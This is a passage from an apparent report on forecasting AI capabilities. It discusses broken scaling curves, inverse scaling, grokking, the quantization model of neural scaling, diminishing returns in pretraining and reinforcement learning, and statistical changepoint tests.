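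Even a detectable trace would not separate the size of a break from its position. With f = 0.1, a break that changes the slope twice as much and comes 7 percent later leaves almost the same early trace. The forecaster could work out roughly where the curve will bend but not how steeply it will fall afterwards. In principle, exact values from any stretch of the curve would determine every constant, so the failure in the noiseless simulation presumably came from the fitting program's limited precision.

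Earlier points are useful if a break is gradual, because the curve starts to bend long before the break. They can also help after a break. In some of Caballero's examples, the extrapolation was accurate even though only one fitted point came after the last break. One point can't determine a slope, so some of the information must have come from the points before the break. After a very sharp break, however, the older points can be useless, and a developer with ten years of results may only be able to use the last two. Caballero and colleagues suggest dropping the older points if this improves predictions for the largest models already trained.

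The formula also shows why flat scores are weak evidence about later performance. An error rate stuck at 75 percent on a four-option test could mean that a is 75 percent and the curve has reached its limit, or that a is 5 percent and the first segment has a slope of zero. The data before any break would be the same in both cases.

### Curves that change direction

Some curves improve, get worse and then improve again. The best-known example is double descent, in which the error on new examples falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of different widths to translate German into English. The test loss rose as the models approached the size at which they could just fit all their training examples, then fell again in larger models. A common explanation is that a model of that size can fit the examples, including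 the misleading ones, in very few ways, and these work badly on new sentences. Larger models can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a better one.

The peak moves to larger models as the training set grows, because a bigger training set takes a bigger model to fit. As a result, at some sizes the models trained on 18,000 sentence pairs did worse than those trained on 4,000. A plain power law never changes direction, so it can't describe this curve. Caballero and colleagues fitted one of Nakkiran's translation curves with a function that has two breaks and extrapolated the final descent, but only from data that included both breaks. Large language models see most of their training text once or a few times and don't come close to fitting all of it, so this kind of break is probably less of a problem for forecasts of pretraining loss.

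Inverse scaling matters more for negative forecasts because it concerns tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) described 11 such tasks, collected through a public contest. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. In the prompt's examples, the good bets always pay off and the bad ones always lose. The test question breaks this pattern, and larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

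Someone who extended those curves would have predicted that the next models would do even worse. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested PaLM models with up to five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. It kept falling on four tasks and improved throughout on the other. OpenAI's GPT-4 later reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect too.

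So a declining score is poor evidence that larger models will lack an ability. Lee and colleagues built this into their forecasting method by assuming that a rising error curve will eventually fall, whereas a broken power law fitted to the same points predicts that it will rise forever. The assumption is sensible, but the four tasks that kept getting worse show that the fall may not come within the range a forecaster cares about.

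### Abrupt learning during a training run

Researchers have studied other breaks by following one model through training, with training steps on the horizontal axis. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported one in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

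The researchers saved snapshots of transformers of many sizes during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed within a short period early in training. The models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text in the same period, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, did not go through this change. The overall loss curve had only a small bump at that point. Someone extending that curve would have predicted the later loss quite well without learning about one of the largest changes in how the model worked.

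Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 after training small transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, a network trained on half of the possible division problems got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do equally well on the other half. For most of that time, no one could have predicted from its accuracy on new problems that it would ever learn to solve them.

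However, such networks were changing internally while their test scores stayed flat. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. They found that it represented the numbers as rotations around a circle, at a handful of frequencies, and added the rotations together. This let them build two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the test score is flat. The first was the loss when they kept only the parts of the network's output that used those frequencies. The second was how well the network could still answer its training problems when they removed those parts, which shows how much it relies on memorised answers.

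Both measures changed long before the network's test accuracy jumped. The network had been gradually building the general method for thousands of steps, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with it.

To calculate these measures, Nanda and colleagues had to know the method the network would end up using and the frequencies it would use, which vary between runs. They got both from a network that had already finished grokking. Barak and colleagues (2022) also found hidden progress during a flat stretch, in networks learning a task that depends on a few bits of a long input, but they knew which bits mattered because they had designed the task. These measures are good evidence that an apparent jump can have a gradual cause. The need to know the solution first also helps explain why most abilities of concern still have no known precursor.

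### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how a loss curve can be smooth even if the model learns each skill abruptly. They suppose that a model learns many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that it either has each one or doesn't. They also suppose that it learns the most frequently needed quanta first and that the frequencies follow a power law, with the kth quantum needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

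In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its tokens from u to v. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of about

L ≈ v + (u − v) / (α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. The part of the loss above v is a power law in n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss is also a power law in model size, with exponent α.

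Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. The table is based on that exponent and on the assumption that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from 4 to 1, which raises the probability of the correct token from 1.8 to 37 percent.

| Skills already learned | Average loss | Tokens that need the next skill | Fall in average loss from learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
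| 10 | 3.35 | 1 in 170 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 2.61 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.00013 |
| 100,000 | 2.10 | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.0000009 |

By the last row of the table, no developer could detect a model learning a single skill by watching the average loss. Suppose that some dangerous ability requires all of the next 1,000 skills. A model could learn them all, and go from failing the task to doing it well, while its loss fell by about 0.0009. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model, one of the most accurate described earlier, was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss, but 0.2 percent of 2.10 is about 0.004, which is larger than that drop.

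If the quantization model is even roughly right, the loss curve can therefore follow its fitted formula perfectly while the curve for a particular task breaks. Premise 3 covers both curves, but the smoothness of the loss curve is no evidence about the task curve. In the model, a task's score jumps if the task depends on one skill or on several close together on the list, and rises a little with each skill if the task uses many spread along it.

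### Tests of the quantization model

The clearest support comes from an artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues designed to fit the theory. They gave small networks 500 subtasks, with frequencies that followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Learning part of the rule doesn't help, because any two of the three bits give no information about the answer. As the researchers increased the training data, the network's loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the average loss over all the subtasks fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills and the power law into the data.

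For natural language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. The quantization model can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills. A theory in which learning is gradual can explain it too, and they admit that this might be the simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one model at each size, so some of the sudden drops could have been noise.

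"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. Two tokens went into the same group if similar changes to the model's parameters would affect both predictions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall as a power law with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but too imprecise to rule out many others.

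Three years later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They made more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. On a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped within a limited period, and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, which roughly followed a power law. Using only those times and one average shape for the drop, the researchers could closely reproduce the rate at which the total loss fell, whether they scaled training steps, data or model size.

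Wang and colleagues also compared three runs with different random seeds and found that the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in each. This makes noise, which Michaud worried about, a less likely explanation for sudden drops. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the seed determined whether a small model learned to add longer numbers. Most tokens in ordinary text require common skills, though, and the seed may matter more for rare or difficult skills. Nobody has tested how much the seed matters for the abilities that safety forecasts are about.

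Wang and colleagues used this regular timing to speed up training. They estimated from a first run when the model learned each token, then trained a second model with more weight on texts containing many tokens that it was expected to learn in the next stage. Its validation loss fell 11 percent faster. But the estimates came from a model that had already learned those tokens, so the result doesn't show that anyone can predict when a model will learn something that no earlier model has learned.

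A drop in loss on one token is also not the same as learning one skill. The S-shaped curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to each token can describe a fairly slow change as well as a sudden one, and they present it as a simple way to find the main drop, not as an exact law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) similarly points out that a jump on a whole task could come from one new computation or from several partial ones. Looking at single tokens can also miss sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the changes in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, and found breakthroughs while the loss on the tokens themselves was falling smoothly.

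Other work conflicts with parts of the model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for subtask frequency from a theory of how data are structured, which supports one of Michaud's assumptions. But it suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found both sudden and slower learning in small transformers trained on algebra problems. The loss dropped sharply when they learned to copy facts from earlier in the prompt, while some of the later mechanisms developed more slowly.

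The model also gets one of its numerical predictions wrong. Rare skills take longer to learn because they have fewer examples, so the model predicts that loss falls with training steps, or with data that the network sees once, with an exponent of α/(α+1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this exponent is usually too low, although the prediction for model size is good. Besiroglu's refit of Hoffmann's formula shows the same mismatch. Its model-size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* suggests an alternative in which the network learns skills one at a time, starting each when the previous one is complete. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to the refit.

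The domino picture drops the assumption that skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticises this assumption, objecting that the quantization model mostly leaves out how skills build on each other. If an ability needs several earlier skills, it could appear soon after the last of them, however common or rare it is in the training text.

### Forecasting from the parts

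Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. In the example above, a model with 100 times as many parameters learns 100 times as many skills, and its rarest skill is about 147 times rarer than the smaller model's rarest. If today's largest model has just learned a skill needed for one token in 22,000, a model about 100 times the size should learn a skill needed for one token in 3.3 million. Identifying the skills is difficult. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out that researchers can find quanta only after a model has learned them, and that the results often don't match any skill that people recognise. Nobody has a good estimate of how many tokens on the internet a model would predict better if it could plan a cyberattack.

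Forecasters can still use the parts without naming them. Hu and colleagues trained three versions of a network to predict how a language model's task scores would change during training. All three received the model's past scores. On HellaSwag, the version that received only those scores had an average error of 0.9 percentage points. Adding the probability that the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens reduced the error to 0.5 points, while adding only averages of those probabilities raised it to 1.8. The version with individual token probabilities also had the lowest overall error across 66 tasks. The forecasts used the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest, which is a fivefold extension. The network had been trained on the complete training histories of other models, which showed how scores on most of these tasks develop. Forecasters have no such histories for an ability that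 has never appeared.

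## Whether diminishing returns in loss rule out large gains in ability

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. Some forecasters conclude that developers will soon be unable to afford further progress, which would rule out large gains in ability even if the scaling curves never break. Their arithmetic is mostly right, but the conclusion about ability depends on assumptions that have held up poorly so far.

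### A million times more compute

Toby Ord set out the calculation in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by a factor k such that

k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

Halving the loss takes a million times more compute, which a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would need ten years to reach. Halving it again would take another factor of a million. The usual graphs make these returns look better than they are because both axes are logarithmic.

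Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, draw the stronger conclusion that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They compare language models with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. These methods are considered slow because cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much computation. If a language model's error falls as computation to the power of −0.1, the same improvement takes 10^10 times as much computation, and with a power of −0.05 it takes 10^20 times as much.

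The exponent may also be hard to improve. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) draws on a theory by Sharma and Kaplan that explains the exponent by the structure of the data. Suppose describing the data takes d independent coordinates, and a model approximates a smooth function of them by dividing the space into N cells and fitting a flat surface in each one. The cells have sides of about N^(−1/d). The error within a cell grows with the square of that length, so the squared error grows with the fourth power, and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). If d is about 100, the exponent is only about 0.04.

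Ord allows that the real-world effects of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures, and he doesn't conclude that ability must level off. A forecaster who infers a ceiling on ability from these numbers has to assume that a large gain in ability requires something like a halving of the loss, and that developers have no cheaper way to achieve it.

### What the floor changes

Kaplan's law has no floor, so it implies that a better model could remove all of the loss. But a model that predicts tosses of a fair coin can't get its average loss below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, even if it has learned everything about the coin. Text is also partly unpredictable, so it makes more sense to ask how much compute it takes to halve the loss above the floor.

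The answer depends on which exponent we use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for small models, after subtracting a loss floor of 1.9. The constants from Hoffmann's paper and Besiroglu's refit give larger exponents.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Loss that halves | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's law | 0.050 | Total | 1,050,000 times |
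| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | Above the floor | 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann's constants | 0.154 | Above the floor | 90 times |
| Besiroglu's refit | 0.178 | Above the floor | 49 times |

Cutting the loss above the floor tenfold takes about 400,000 times more compute with the refit's exponent, but 57 billion times more with Gundlach's. So the more moderate of Coveney and Succi's two figures could still be about right, depending on which exponent is correct.

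Subtracting the floor also shows that little of the total loss can still be removed. For a model like Chinchilla, 49 times the compute would halve the loss above the floor but lower the total only from 1.97 to about 1.90. Succi and colleagues use this point to answer critics who say they ignored the floor. They show that the running exponent, the slope of the total loss at a given scale, shrinks towards zero as the floor comes to dominate. Besiroglu's refit gives a running exponent of only about 0.014 for Chinchilla. Succi and colleagues conclude that the current approach is unsustainable with or without a floor.

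The running exponent correctly describes the total loss, but it counts the floor as error. By this measure, a model that has nearly mastered the coin is making almost no progress, even if it halves its remaining error with every step.

### How much a small fall in loss can bring

Language models have become much more capable without their loss falling by half. Ord puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so each model used about 70 times as much as the one before. With an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by 19 percent, and the whole 5,000-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 lowers it by 35 percent. Ord accepts that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a very noticeable improvement on the model before.

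OpenAI's figures also show large changes in ability alongside modest changes in loss. The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss only about 16 percent lower than GPT-4's. Post-training accounts for part of that change in ability, but the results still did not require the loss to halve.

None of this guarantees that the next 16 percent will be as useful. Some jobs, including those Coveney and Succi have in mind, need extremely low error rates, and a model may have to improve a great deal before anyone can trust it with them. But Coveney and Succi also call loss a "slippery and ill-defined concept", which weakens their argument. If loss is a poor measure of how well a model does science, a slow fall in loss is weak evidence that its science will improve slowly.

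### Better algorithms and the slope of the curve

Developers can also reach a lower loss without more compute by improving their algorithms. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that training compute grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these increase effective compute, the amount the old algorithms would have needed, about twelvefold a year. Ord argues that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the power law and leave its poor exponent unchanged. But the constant matters a lot for a forecast with a date, because a millionfold increase takes less than six years at twelvefold a year, compared with ten years at fourfold.

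Some improvements also change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them using the compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Davidson, Denain and colleagues defined in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is how many times as much training compute a developer would need to get the same result without the improvement. If a new method matches the old one with a fifth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

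Gundlach and colleagues compared small Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, because its curve is steeper. However, undoing four later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the slope. Ord's reply is therefore right about those four improvements but wrong about the invention of the Transformer.

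Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on a trend line for notable models, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Hoffmann's better balance of model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the total. All the other improvements the team counted contributed a combined factor of only 2.6.

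Those large numbers come from a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion is about. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap. But they may have underestimated how many improvements depend on scale. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate sevenfold and twentyfold gains, both growing with compute.

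An improvement of this kind may look useless in a small experiment but be very valuable in a large one, so the curve from today's small models may not reveal this. Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on growing compute, in which case further progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculates that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the scales developers used, but that the gain would have been 155 times if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

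The size of this effect depends on how people measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how fast algorithms would improve if AI systems did the research without additional hardware. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might do only as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a gain of 2.5. Davidson thinks companies compare models only a short time apart, so growth in compute inflates their estimates only a little. Comparing today's models with an LSTM inflates the estimate far more, because compute has grown enormously since the LSTM was trained.

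Estimates of the overall rate of progress are very uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times. This estimate includes post-training, and better data may account for much of the fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added up to less than a factor of ten since 2018. Both can be true if most of the progress came from sources other than those improvements. At ten times a year, six years of progress would equal the factor of a million in Ord's calculation.

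### Gains that pretraining compute does not record

By 2023 it was already clear that developers could buy a lot of ability for very little compute after pretraining. Davidson and colleagues surveyed published techniques of this kind and found that most had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training. These are some of their estimates:

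| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
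| Training on clean scientific text and taking the most common answer | Over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | 10% | Over 64 times |

The last row describes Minerva, the model that passed 40 percent on the MATH test. A factor of 2,000 is about eleven doublings of compute, and Minerva's developers achieved the equivalent with further training that used a tenth of the original training compute, plus more compute per answer.

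Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they had little confidence in any single number. Most of the figures are lower bounds, because they came from cases where an improved small model beat a larger one. The gains also apply only to particular tasks. Teaching a model to use a calculator doesn't improve its writing, whereas more pretraining helps with almost everything.

Such gains might run out for a model of a given size. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in thousands of open-weight models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of post-trained models exceed, then checked whether later models stayed within that boundary. On four of six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, the boundary held steady from one period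 to the next. On hard mathematics problems it kept rising, so later models scored higher with the same pretraining compute.

This is the best evidence that pretraining compute can limit ability after post-training, at least on some tasks. But the main test covered only models released up to March 2025, and each check extended only one period ahead, about three months. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary, and the boundary on mathematics, where reinforcement learning has been especially useful, had already moved.

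### Saturation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, describes a model's pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how quickly the pass rate rises. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the study behind this curve used more than 400,000 hours of processor time.

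A ceiling in this formula applies only to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems, so it is weaker support for a negative forecast than it seems. In Khatri's experiments, a larger model outperformed a smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A pass rate also can't exceed 100 percent, so the curve for any fixed set of problems has to flatten, even if the model could go on to learn harder ones.

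Forecasters also can't tell where the ceiling is until training gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears late, beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. In the following invented example, the pass rate starts at 20 percent, its ceiling is 70 percent, and the data end at 200 units of compute.

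| Compute | S-curve with a 70% ceiling | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 100 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 400 | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| 1,600 | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| 6,400 | 69.2% | 95.0% |

At twice the largest compute in the data, the two forecasts differ by less than 2 points. At 32 times, the score has nearly stopped improving in one forecast and is nearly perfect in the other. This agrees with the experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, in which both curves extrapolated well to about twice the compute in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning.

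In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In OpenAI's results, the same gain took either 100 times more inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford such increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started from a very low base. Ord expects the increases to become impractical soon, so that most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

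Reinforcement learning also provides sparse feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model may generate a million tokens on a long task and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. This implies roughly a millionth as much information per operation as in pretraining. The comparison shows why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but it doesn't measure how useful the information is. Learning that a plan worked can teach a model something that predicting another million words of web text would not.

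The two stages of training also help each other. Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen until a model sometimes succeeds. Forethought cites research in which small models levelled off far below larger, longer-trained ones. A slightly lower pretraining loss could therefore make a large difference later, because reinforcement learning would have more successes to strengthen.

### The wall of 2024 and what followed

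In late 2024, reports that the newest models had improved less than their developers hoped led many people to say that pretraining had hit a wall. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had predicted this in a 2022 article, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", where he argued that the measures that improved with scale were not the ones that mattered. He repeated the case in Fortune in February 2025.

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the claim about a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". The review *On GPT-4.5* praised its knowledge, writing and taste but advised people to use other models for reasoning and code.

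In hindsight, GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to what would happen next. It was more capable than GPT-4o, so more pretraining had helped, but it was less capable than o3, which had a higher pretraining loss but much more reinforcement learning. People were comparing a model improved by pretraining with models that were improving faster through reinforcement learning.

Pretraining didn't stop improving either. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 kept falling after GPT-4.5, through GPT-6.2 Astra, and fell faster in 2026 than before. Raschka takes this as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and had only become boring while attention moved to reinforcement learning. The chart doesn't show compute, so OpenAI may have used a great deal of it for each improvement, as Ord's argument would predict.

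The forecast about ability was less accurate. AI has since produced major results in mathematics, which demands very reliable reasoning, without anything like a 10^10-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI likewise describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Coveney and Succi considered only ordinary language models, not reasoning models, so the mathematical results don't directly refute their paper. But for the same reason, the paper doesn't establish what AI systems in general will be unable to do.

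### The forecasts that survive

Diminishing returns can still rule out a low loss for a particular recipe and budget. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the exponent from Besiroglu's refit applies. Halving the loss above the floor with the same recipe would cost about $49 billion, and halving it again would cost $2.4 trillion. A forecaster can be fairly confident that nobody will pay for the second halving in the next few years. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the first halving would cost only $1 billion after about three and a half years.

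To turn this into a limit on ability, the forecaster needs evidence like Zhang's that scores at a given compute have stopped rising, even after the best available post-training. The limit would apply only to the tasks tested, and only while training methods stay roughly the same. Ord points out that people become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet, which means that much more efficient ways of learning must exist. If someone discovers one, developers could immediately use it with all the computing power they have already built.

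Rising cost also affects who can use an ability. If Ord is right that further gains will come mainly from longer reasoning, a new ability may first appear at a price of thousands of dollars per task. A forecast that no AI system will have the ability that year would then be wrong, even if few people could afford to use it. For some dangers, whether any system has the ability matters more than how many people can afford it, because a government or a criminal group might need to use it only once.

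## How other sciences test for a changepoint

Before extending a trend, a forecaster can at least check whether it has already changed. Economists, climate scientists and engineers have long faced the same problem, and they use changepoint tests, which are statistical tests for whether and where a data series changed its level or slope. The tests are good at confirming large changes that happened some time ago, but much worse at detecting recent ones, which matter most for a forecast.

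### A change at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for cases where the researcher already has a date in mind, such as the day a law came into force. The researcher fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better than chance would explain. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the formula:

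F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. There are n observations, and each line has k constants, where k is two for a straight line. If nothing changed, F is usually around 1. The researcher concludes that something changed if F exceeds a critical value, chosen so that F exceeds it only 5 percent of the time when there is no break.

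Suppose a series has 20 observations and fitting two lines instead of one reduces the sum of squared errors from 100 to 70. Then F = (30/2) / (70/16) = 3.4. The critical value is 3.6, so even a 30 percent reduction is not quite enough to show a break in such a short series.

The test also depends on having the right date. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the slope of a relationship tripled halfway through. F was 374 with the break placed at the true date, 11 with it placed a quarter of the way through, and 18 with it placed three quarters of the way through. All three values were significant because the change was so large, but a smaller change could easily be missed at the wrong date.

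Another version of the test fits a line to the earlier data and checks whether the later points are further from its predictions than expected. In a simulated series whose average level rose halfway through, the test statistic was 9.1 when Zivot held back the last 100 points, but only 1.06 when he held back the last 25. In the second case, the fitted data already included 75 points from after the break, so the last 25 looked normal. A forecaster who compares only the newest results with everything before them can miss an old break in the same way.

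### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of the break, and people suspect one because the graph seems to bend. Richard Quandt's solution, also from 1960, was to calculate Chow's statistic at every possible date and take the largest. This needs a higher critical value because the more dates are tested, the more likely it is that at least one statistic will be large by chance. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the increase in false alarms is smaller, but it is still serious.

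The usual statistical tables don't apply to Quandt's statistic, because if there is no break then there is no true date to estimate. Donald Andrews worked out the right critical values in 1993. According to the corrected table in Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, they rise with the range of dates searched. For a change in one constant, at the 5 percent level, they are:

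| Dates searched | Critical value | Equivalent in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One date, chosen in advance | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 2.53 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 2.95 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 3.12 |

A change of 2.5 standard errors is therefore significant if the researcher had a reason to expect it on that date, but not if the researcher found the date by searching. Picking the date by eye also counts as searching, even if the researcher then runs only one test.

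The table assumes a long series, and even half a century of quarterly data can be too short for it to be accurate. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, and the table implies a 0.8 percent probability of getting a value that large by chance. When Hansen instead estimated the probability by simulating similar data with no break, it was 10.6 percent.

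The search normally leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the series, since a line through a few points at either end can have almost any slope. In a ten-year record, this excludes the last 18 months. Hansen points out that the test has low power against breaks near the end, which is a critical period for forecasting. Special tests for the end of a series exist, but they rely on the same few points.

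The date of a break can be uncertain even when the break itself is clear. The volatility of US growth fell sharply in the early 1980s, and Hansen's best estimate of the date was the third quarter of 1983. One standard method gave a 90 percent interval of three quarters around it, while a more conservative one gave an interval from late 1980 to late 1993.

### More than one break

A long series may have several breaks. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical, because 200 observations allow about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks. But those combinations are all made from the same roughly 20,000 possible stretches of data. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, describe an efficient method that calculates the error for each stretch once, then finds the set of stretches with the lowest total error.

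The total error never rises when the researcher adds another break, so something has to limit their number. Segmented regression, which fits a chain of straight lines, often uses a penalty for this. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N

L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of constants the model uses, and N is the number of observations. The researcher picks the model with the lowest BIC. In a record of 54 years, ln N is about 4. If each break adds two constants, its date and a new slope, then a break must reduce −2 ln L by more than about 8 to lower the BIC.

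### Watching data as they arrive

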